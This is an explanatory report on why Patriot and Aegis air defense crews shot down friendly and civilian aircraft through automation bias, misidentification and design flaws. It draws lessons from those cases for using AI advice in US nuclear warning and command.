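# Lessons from air defense automation failures for AI advice in nuclear command

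## How do people and machines share the work in air defense and nuclear warning?

An air defense system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, identifies them and shoots down the hostile ones. A nuclear warning system watches for missile launches with satellites and radar, so that a national leader can respond before the warheads arrive. In both, computers do most of the sensing and sorting, while people decide whether to use force, or at least have the power to stop it. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, the United States has divided the work roughly this way since SAGE, a Cold War network that used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors toward bombers.

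Systems that divide work between people and machines have failed before, and the deadliest failures were in air defense. Trained crews using Patriot, a US Army ground-based missile system, and Aegis, a Navy system aboard warships, have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. The US military now intends to bring artificial intelligence into nuclear command, mainly to inform the people who decide. AI advice in that setting means any AI output that a person weighs before deciding, whether a classification, a summary, an assessment or a recommended option.

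When a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marks an incoming missile, the crew may have a minute or less to accept or doubt it. The computer has given them little reason to doubt it before, and much of the information they could check it against comes from the same computer. In 2004, after Patriot batteries had shot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defense systems, had warned the Army about this problem in 1992. Officers who watch for nuclear attack have a few more minutes to decide, but a missed attack or a false alarm could do far more harm.

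### From radar contact to missile launch

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a truck-mounted control station and as many as eight launchers. The US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes how they work together. The radar searches its sector. When it detects an object, the computer in the control station opens a track, a record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity, which the computer updates as new radar data arrive.

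Two judgments follow, and they are easy to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars. Identification determines whose it is and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that both Patriot and Aegis base this label on the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions and its response to IFF.

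In identification friend or foe (IFF), an air defense unit sends a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The transponder may have failed, the crew may have set the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns Aegis crews about faulty IFF equipment and tells them to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

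An early mistake in classification can also make the IFF check ineffective. Missiles carry no friendly transponder, so once the computer has classified an aircraft as a missile, the crew would expect no reply to an IFF query. US commanders knew that IFF practice needed work. A November 2001 memorandum directed the services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military form of the query, and led to the Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

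The crew must then decide whether to engage under the rules of engagement and any airspace orders in force, and it seldom does so alone. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. The director has a voice circuit to brigade headquarters for questions of identity, and the assistant has another for engagements. In the command arrangement Hawley describes, an Air Force authority above them grants permission to fire. The phrase "human in the loop" often covers several people in different places, each with part of the information.

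If the answer is yes, the computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and a two-way data link steers it to the target's vicinity. There the missile's own seeker takes over part of the guidance. A person can still abort while the missile is in flight. This is the last chance to correct an error, but the flight is very short, so someone has to notice the error quickly.

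### What the person does in each mode

Nobody in a modern system tracks the target or steers the missile by hand. The modes differ in whether a person or the machine labels the track and in what happens if the crew does nothing. The comparison below follows Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two American systems. In Aegis, "doctrine" means a set of rules the crew can switch on, and "SM" stands for Standard Missile.

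| Function | What the machine does | What the person does | Name in Patriot | Name in Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Assigns the identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the identity by preset criteria | May check the label | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine, IFF doctrine |
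| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Must order the engagement | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Automatic engagement | Fires on targets that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a crew can keep the firing decision for itself while the computer labels the tracks. The person who approves a shot is then relying on the computer's earlier identification of the target. Aegis also has a function called drop-track doctrine, which removes tracks from the display when they fit the criteria for clutter such as weather. This spares the crew a great deal of useless work, but it also means they never consider the tracks that the software removes.

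In semi-automatic mode, the system still needs the operator's approval to fire. Automatic mode turns the job into supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed. A Patriot crew, for example, watches the system engage missiles and stays ready to halt it. Hawley regards this as a different kind of work from operating a weapon, and thinks people do it badly. They have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, then understand the situation well enough to intervene at once.

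One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles. Once an operator gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, which Hawley considers reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered and ambiguous air, where misidentifying a track is more likely. Its automatic mode also gives a crew few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave that mode off. The case for turning it on came from short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. That case is still strong, because a crew that insisted on handling each engagement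 itself could lose the battle when many missiles are inbound at once.

### From missile launch to presidential decision

Nuclear command covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects nuclear attack and controls its own nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version, often abbreviated NC3, comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. This section focuses on the chain that runs from detecting a missile's hot exhaust plume to one person's decision.

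Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket during its boost phase, within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Software generates an alert when these signals exceed preset thresholds. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Confirming a warning with two different types of sensor is called "dual phenomenology". Hays, however, suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

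People then assess the alert. A warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether the missile is real, according to a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017). In the same broadcast, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, said the assessment then goes to the Pentagon war room. If the missile seems to be heading for the United States, the war room brings the president and senior advisers into an emergency conference.

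Hays divides the conferences into three levels. The first assesses the warning data, the second coordinates a response as evidence of a launch grows stronger, and the third oversees sending orders. Each follows a script so that participants share the essential information quickly and complete the required checks. In the conference with the president, military advisers describe and assess the attack, and the commander of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president considers this advice and then decides, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) describes. A launch order then requires authentication codes and an encrypted message to missile, submarine or bomber crews.

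An intercontinental missile needs less than thirty minutes to reach the United States. Hays puts the warning time at fifteen to thirty minutes, or only minutes for a missile launched from a nearby submarine. That time must cover detection, the three-minute assessment, assembling the conference, transmitting an order and launching the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018), analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes left to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

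The flight times are more certain than the other figures because they follow from physics and distance. The ten minutes and the three minutes are estimates and accounts from outside the government of procedures that remain largely secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer parts of their description. The shortest deadline also assumes that the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. American planners created that option during the Cold War so that a massive surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. A president could instead wait for the first detonations, or until the whole attack is over, before retaliating. The US government deliberately leaves unclear which of these it would do. A Patriot crew cannot wait for impact, because an interceptor launched after the missile lands is useless.

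Much less is publicly known about Russia's system. Saltini and colleagues describe it as broadly similar to the American one in that it is vast, decades old, and built to serve a single decision-maker. The best-known difference is Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former officials and journalists, and its present condition is uncertain.

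### Where AI advice could enter

Most of the nuclear warning and command chain already uses some automation. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterizes possible threats from sensor data, software that tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, and decision aids that show command centers their options and the consequences. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the warning systems are still only semi-automated and that human operators interpret the incoming data.

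AI advice could enter first at the sensors, where a model might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a reading that looks more like a broken instrument than an attack. One contractor has already worked on machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks. Next, AI could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment for the warning team, perhaps with a stated level of confidence. The team would have three minutes to agree or disagree with it. Later, a system could summarize the situation for the commanders in conference, or propose and rank the responses that Strategic Command puts to the president. It could also reorder target lists as new intelligence arrives.

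Outputs early in the chain shape everything after them. A Patriot operator can call up the data behind a track, but a president on a conference call hears an assessment that has already passed through software, a warning team and a command center, with almost no way to go back to the sensor readings. This resembles semi-automatic engagement in air defense with identification done elsewhere, because a person must give the order but did not label the track. The generals and analysts between the sensor and the president may object, but it is less clear whether they would object to an AI assessment when they have only minutes and nothing better to rely on.

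In the United States, only the president has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and even the most senior officers only advise. Using AI for advice would not give a machine that authority. General John Hyten, when he led Strategic Command, described his job as giving advice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). AI advice would reach the president alongside advice from people, or would shape that advice before the president received it.

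Official commitments mostly protect human authority over the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a US defense law for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's order. Both would allow an assessment produced entirely by AI, provided a person gave the order. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, went further and promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. His promise covers the advice itself but does not specify what the human must do, and a crew member who approves a Patriot shot is also in the loop.

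### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. It can occur without advanced technology. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, which prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because of a faulty accounting system. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were stealing than that the software was wrong.

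Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, as when a Patriot crew in 2003 fired on a British jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a warning officer might overlook signs of a real launch that the system did not flag. Omission errors are harder to notice because they often leave no decision to examine afterward. Filters that reduce clutter on a display can make them more likely.

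People also make the opposite error, under-trust, which means rejecting or ignoring correct machine output. An air defense crew might take a real incoming missile for another glitch, hold its fire and let the missile through. In nuclear warning, officers could dismiss a real attack until radar data or the first detonation confirms it. Training operators to doubt the machine can reduce commission errors but still leave them prone to under-trust, particularly if most of the alarms they have seen were false.

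## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they had about 60 Patriot batteries in the region to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The batteries had no mission against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that the batteries did their assigned job well. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But Patriot missiles also destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

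Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even very rare identification failures could lead to a shootdown.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet up. The Royal Air Force names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

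The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. Patriot's computer assigns that label based on an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent toward an airfield met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

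The crew queried the track and got no reply, which seemed to confirm the computer's classification. But the computer had based that classification partly on the lack of a reply, so the crew was in effect counting the same evidence twice. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification.

The Tornado probably failed to answer the battery's IFF queries because of a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. If the power failure disabled every mode, loading them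 would not have prevented the accident. The board concluded only that their absence made the accident more likely.

The battery also had a poor connection to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery relied on a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had seen a wider picture of the airspace. The poor connection may also be why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes, although the board lists the two as separate contributory factors.

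The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defense without the usual permission from higher command, an exception that the Air Force withdrew after the second shootdown. A crew that waits for permission while an anti-radiation missile approaches may lose the radar and perhaps be killed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to act. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

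US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but faulted the rules themselves, which authorized fire at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile and so did not protect an aircraft misclassified as one. The crew's training was also a problem. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats, with little on the particular threats from Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

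Some of the causes lay outside the battery. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. The separate procedure for aircraft with broken IFF did not help a crew that did not know its IFF was broken.

### The F-16 near Najaf

A day or two later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. In the Washington Post account quoted in *PATRIOTS AIM AT FRIENDLY FORCES* (2003), the battery had apparently locked its radar onto the fighter and prepared to fire. The pilot responded with a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish and injured no one. A Patriot crew in Kuwait had just killed two allied airmen because it believed that an anti-radiation missile was coming.

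The Defense Science Board instead describes the incident as an attack on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Both accounts may be true, since a pilot who detects a radar lock may not know whose radar it is. But only the newspaper's account involves a Patriot error as well as a pilot error.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

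By then the batteries' screens were also showing missiles that did not exist, a problem that had played no known part in the Tornado's loss. The television reporter Robert Riggs was embedded with the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18. Riggs (2004), *Blue On Blue*, describes an episode in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers were watching what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks on purpose, so crews could not practice on them. A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks, but according to an internal Army report, the units in Kuwait never received that information.

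Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered an explanation in a paper that he called an informed guess. A radar finds an object's distance by timing an echo, multiplying by the speed of light and dividing by two, because the pulse travels out and back. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considered two similar radars in the same operating mode tracking one aircraft. If one radar picks up an echo of the other's pulse, it times that echo from the wrong starting moment. The error in path length is

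dL = c·dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the difference in timing between the pulses, and dR is the difference in the distance they travel. The false target appears at a range that is wrong by dL/2. A timing difference of one ten-thousandth of a second is enough to put it about 15 kilometers from where the aircraft really is. If the difference drifts, the false target also appears to move, at a speed unrelated to the aircraft's.

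Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one, had recently written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". No public account gives clock times for what followed, but the order of events is fairly clear.

One battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command post, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later another battery, Echo, which was closer to the front near Karbala, detected it too. Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and Riggs's sources said the symbol looked unlike any of the earlier false tracks. The predicted impact point mattered a good deal. Patriot crews let six real Iraqi missiles go because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard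 Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Thomas Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) quotes Central Command's finding that matching reports then made the two batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" they were detecting the same hostile missile. But the reports were hardly independent, because both batteries used the same kind of radar. If Postol is right, the agreement between neighboring radars was even weaker evidence, because their proximity created the false track.

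At the command post, the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to be prepared, but either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. While the launchers were on standby, the computer could still decide to fire and only the launch itself was blocked, so the order to ready them also gave consent to shoot.

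Pressing one tab would have shown Echo's crew more data about the track, including whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery launched two interceptors before anyone could read that data. A few seconds later, the screen showed that the missile was gone, and the crew celebrated.

Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew it had engaged an aircraft. In his reconstruction, the interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile at the predicted point, found nothing, and locked onto White's jet nearby. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, but the summary does not explain how. Postol's theory lies between the two, since the false track would have been an echo of a real aircraft but displaced from it. The evidence to settle the matter probably does not exist, because none of the battalion's data recorders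 was working.

About 100 miles to the south, another of the battalion's batteries, Alpha, saw the second F/A-18 change on its screen from an unknown object to an enemy missile. Alpha had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but it was farther back and had more time. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

### What remains in dispute

The accounts differ on how much of the firing was automatic. For the F/A-18, Hawley says explicitly that the batteries were in automatic mode, and Riggs's sources also describe an order that set off an automated launch. In the Post's account of the official summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which makes the shot sound deliberate. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not describe the violation.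 The launch order in the summary may be the order to ready the launchers, since that order led to a launch.

It is unclear which mode the Patriot crew was using when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and could have delayed, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but it did not name the mode. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic" without distinguishing the incidents, and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. If the crew was using semi-automatic mode, a person approved the launch, and requiring that approval did not prevent the first shootdown.

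Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent were friendly-fire shootdowns. The news item *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) says Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses, and later writers have repeated the resulting 25 percent. The higher figure appears to include the F-16, at which no Patriot fired, so 11 is the better count of engagements in which Patriot fired. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* leads with nine intercepts out of nine, which is correct but omits the two fatal engagements.

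### Why Hawley expected it

In 2004 the Army asked its research laboratory to explain the shootdowns, and Hawley was on the team. In his 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone*, he groups the causes under two headings. The first, "undisciplined automation", was the developers' fault. They automated every function they could and left the crew the rest, which was mostly watching and overriding. The second, "automation misuse", was automation bias among the crews. Hawley puts little blame on them for it because they had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

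The problem began with the engagement logic that Patriot inherited from Safeguard, whose users would have tolerated a very high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot's designers included the automatic mode partly because it was available and partly because a mostly automated defense might be useful in some Cold War emergency. In early studies, Hawley found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air defense because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The crew had to handle those, if they had the time and skill.

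The Army was cautious about automatic mode at first, but this changed during the 1991 Gulf War. By then Patriot had upgrades for use against ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotes of near-misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came home delighted with the system. Patriot's record probably did not justify that reaction. MIT Technology Review credits Postol with first exposing the system's poor performance in that war. The Army nonetheless went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

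Hawley argued against this course in 1992, while working on another air defense project. In his paper "The Human Side of Automation", he drew on existing research on how people supervise automated systems to urge caution about automatic mode in air defense. The people developing the system and its training were not persuaded, the project ended, and the paper went unpublished. Twelve years later he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

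This is Hawley's own account, and he does not claim to have foreseen the particular accidents. He writes that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a given system, but very weak at predicting when or how often they will happen. But others reached similar conclusions about the Army's attitude. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized developers and users for "blind faith in technology". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) recount in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the laboratory's study, was troubled by an "absolute trust in automation" among crews.

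The Army board objected that crews learned rote drills at the expense of critical thinking. Units needed certified operators for their crew rotation, and an operator could earn the certificate by executing set procedures correctly. Hawley objects that this makes operators brittle in the same way as the software. Drills prepare a crew for situations that someone has anticipated, which the computer can usually handle without help, but the crew is there to handle the unanticipated ones. Routine reassignment then moved many operators out of the job before they became really good at it.

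Hawley describes the result as the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, the design writer Donald Norman's phrase for the region between manual control and full, reliable automation. Such a system still needs a person to intervene at critical moments, but it does so much of the work that the person is poorly prepared to intervene. Long monitoring dulls attention, and operators who seldom do the job become less familiar with it. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because designers introduce automation thinking it outperforms people and then rely on people to notice when it is wrong. Hawley thinks an undertrained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode is selected.

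### How much was decided before the war

In *Machine Failing*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that most explanations of military accidents look mainly at what happens once a military is using a system, and neglect how it bought and built the software. He criticizes two established theories on these grounds. Normal accidents theory holds that disasters are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little slack between steps. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations respond that experienced, safety-minded teams can run hazardous technology well.

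The American military has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds to them, and operators test the product near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Awkward displays remain, nobody discovers how soldiers will use the system, and even known defects go unrepaired. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

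Ding's best example of the harm comes from 1991, when a timing error built up in Patriot's software during long continuous operation and made its tracking less precise. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Crews did run it that long, and a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The people writing the software needed a better understanding of how soldiers used it, not better judgment from anyone in the battery.

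The Tornado shootdown fits this account well. Ding cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who notes that operational tests had already shown the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. The weakness of IFF was also known. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". The Defense Science Board had seen Mode 4 perform badly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that no one had found the resolve to fix it.

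The F/A-18 shootdown fits this explanation less well, as Ding partly admits. Neighboring radars produced false tracks, an unexpected interaction of the kind normal accidents theory predicts, and a better development process might not have found it. But by March 2003 the problem was common knowledge in Kuwait. Riggs watched an officer write daily reports about the false tracks, and the officer said the reports went to higher command. Acquisition cannot explain why aircrews heard nothing about them, or why Patriot units in one country did not learn what a battery in another had already seen. The Defense Science Board found the same isolation during combat, when a battery "can be very much alone". Patriot batteries, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably share or match their tracks.

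Ding and Hawley emphasize different causes, but both blame the acquisition process, which Hawley calls an "irreversible waterfall". Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work, but they disagree about what better crews could have achieved. Hawley wants operators to have much more expertise, but Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk substantially, because Patriot's identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer.

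The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and Alpha's officers overruled the computer using data that Patriot already provided. Still, a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it needs a strong reason to wait, and neither the software nor the training supplied one. With tighter classification criteria, the crew that shot down the Tornado would not have had to choose between firing and waiting.

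### Should the tactical director have stopped it?

The Army board put more responsibility on an individual. According to Hawley, it recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, because it judged that enough evidence was available at the time. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

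Alpha's restraint is the best evidence for the Army board's view, because it shows that officers in the same battalion, with the same equipment on the same night, could doubt a missile symbol and check it. But they did so before launching, and from well to the rear. The tactical director faced a track that two batteries had reported, with an impact point on one of them, and by Riggs's account only a few seconds passed between the launch and the apparent kill. Someone who believed the order had only readied the launchers would first have had to realize that missiles were in the air. The better opportunity came earlier, when a different order, or a battery in semi-automatic mode, would have left time to check the track's speed.

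The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, so the decision was right. If one had been a real missile, the officers would have let it through for the same reason.

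## Why did Aegis cruisers shoot down an airliner in 1988 and a friendly jet in 2024?

The Navy had for years given people more of the work, which seems an obvious remedy for Patriot's failures. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army and the Navy ran similar systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors share the job of identifying a track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, and Navy training holds them responsible for the result. Even so, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024, in each case after the captain decided to fire.

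### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, Washington told its commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Before the July 4 weekend of 1988, intelligence reports warned of an unusual Iranian attack. Iran had also just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners used too.

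On July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate opened fire on the boats at 06:43 Greenwich time, and the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late and heading toward the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, uses the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what happened next. The ranges and altitudes below come from the tapes.

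| Greenwich time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Events aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator sees a military IFF code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be commercial |
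| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterward, crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats for most of this time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. The ship turned to aim the other, so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew directs the fighting. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and left the aircraft to an experienced air warfare adviser in the next seat. He had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he turned the key.

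The F-14 report came from a real radio signal that an operator attributed to the wrong aircraft. Mode II is a military IFF code, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner transmitted Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight. But when an operator selected its track near the airfield and queried it, a separate IFF readout showed Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The readout accepted replies only from a set area of airspace, which did not move with the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, the airliner flew toward the ship while the readout was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions made radio signals travel unusually far that morning, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

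The Mode II code appeared only once, early in the flight. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried the track again and got only Mode III, but still believed the aircraft was an F-14. By then another crew member had put an "F-14" tag on the large screen in front of the captain.

Reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began announcing that it was descending and speeding up, repeated the warning in every gap on the voice circuit, and ended up yelling. The adviser passed this on to Rogers as fact without checking the adviser's own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser told investigators, explaining that the people reporting had been reliable before.

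Others had a chance to question the identification. When an officer said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment, but the comment had no further effect. The task force commander, aboard a flagship in Bahrain, approved the engagement on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. But he had no usable live data link, so he relied on the *Vincennes*'s description of the threat and had no independent information about the aircraft.

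The airliner's failure to answer warnings was also weaker evidence of an attack than the crew thought. Rogers counted its silence against it, but an airliner in ordinary flight might have stayed silent, as an attacking fighter would. Fogarty concluded that the pilots, busy with takeoff and two air traffic controllers, were probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency. He also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

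Eighteen miles away, the frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew took it for a routine civilian flight, and its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned to another contact. As with the Patriot battery that held its fire in 2003, a second crew had similar data and made a better judgment, but under easier conditions, since the airliner was not heading for the *Sides*. The captain's reasons included the aircraft's course and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may have correctly judged that it was no threat without being sure it was an airliner.

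### What did Aegis display?

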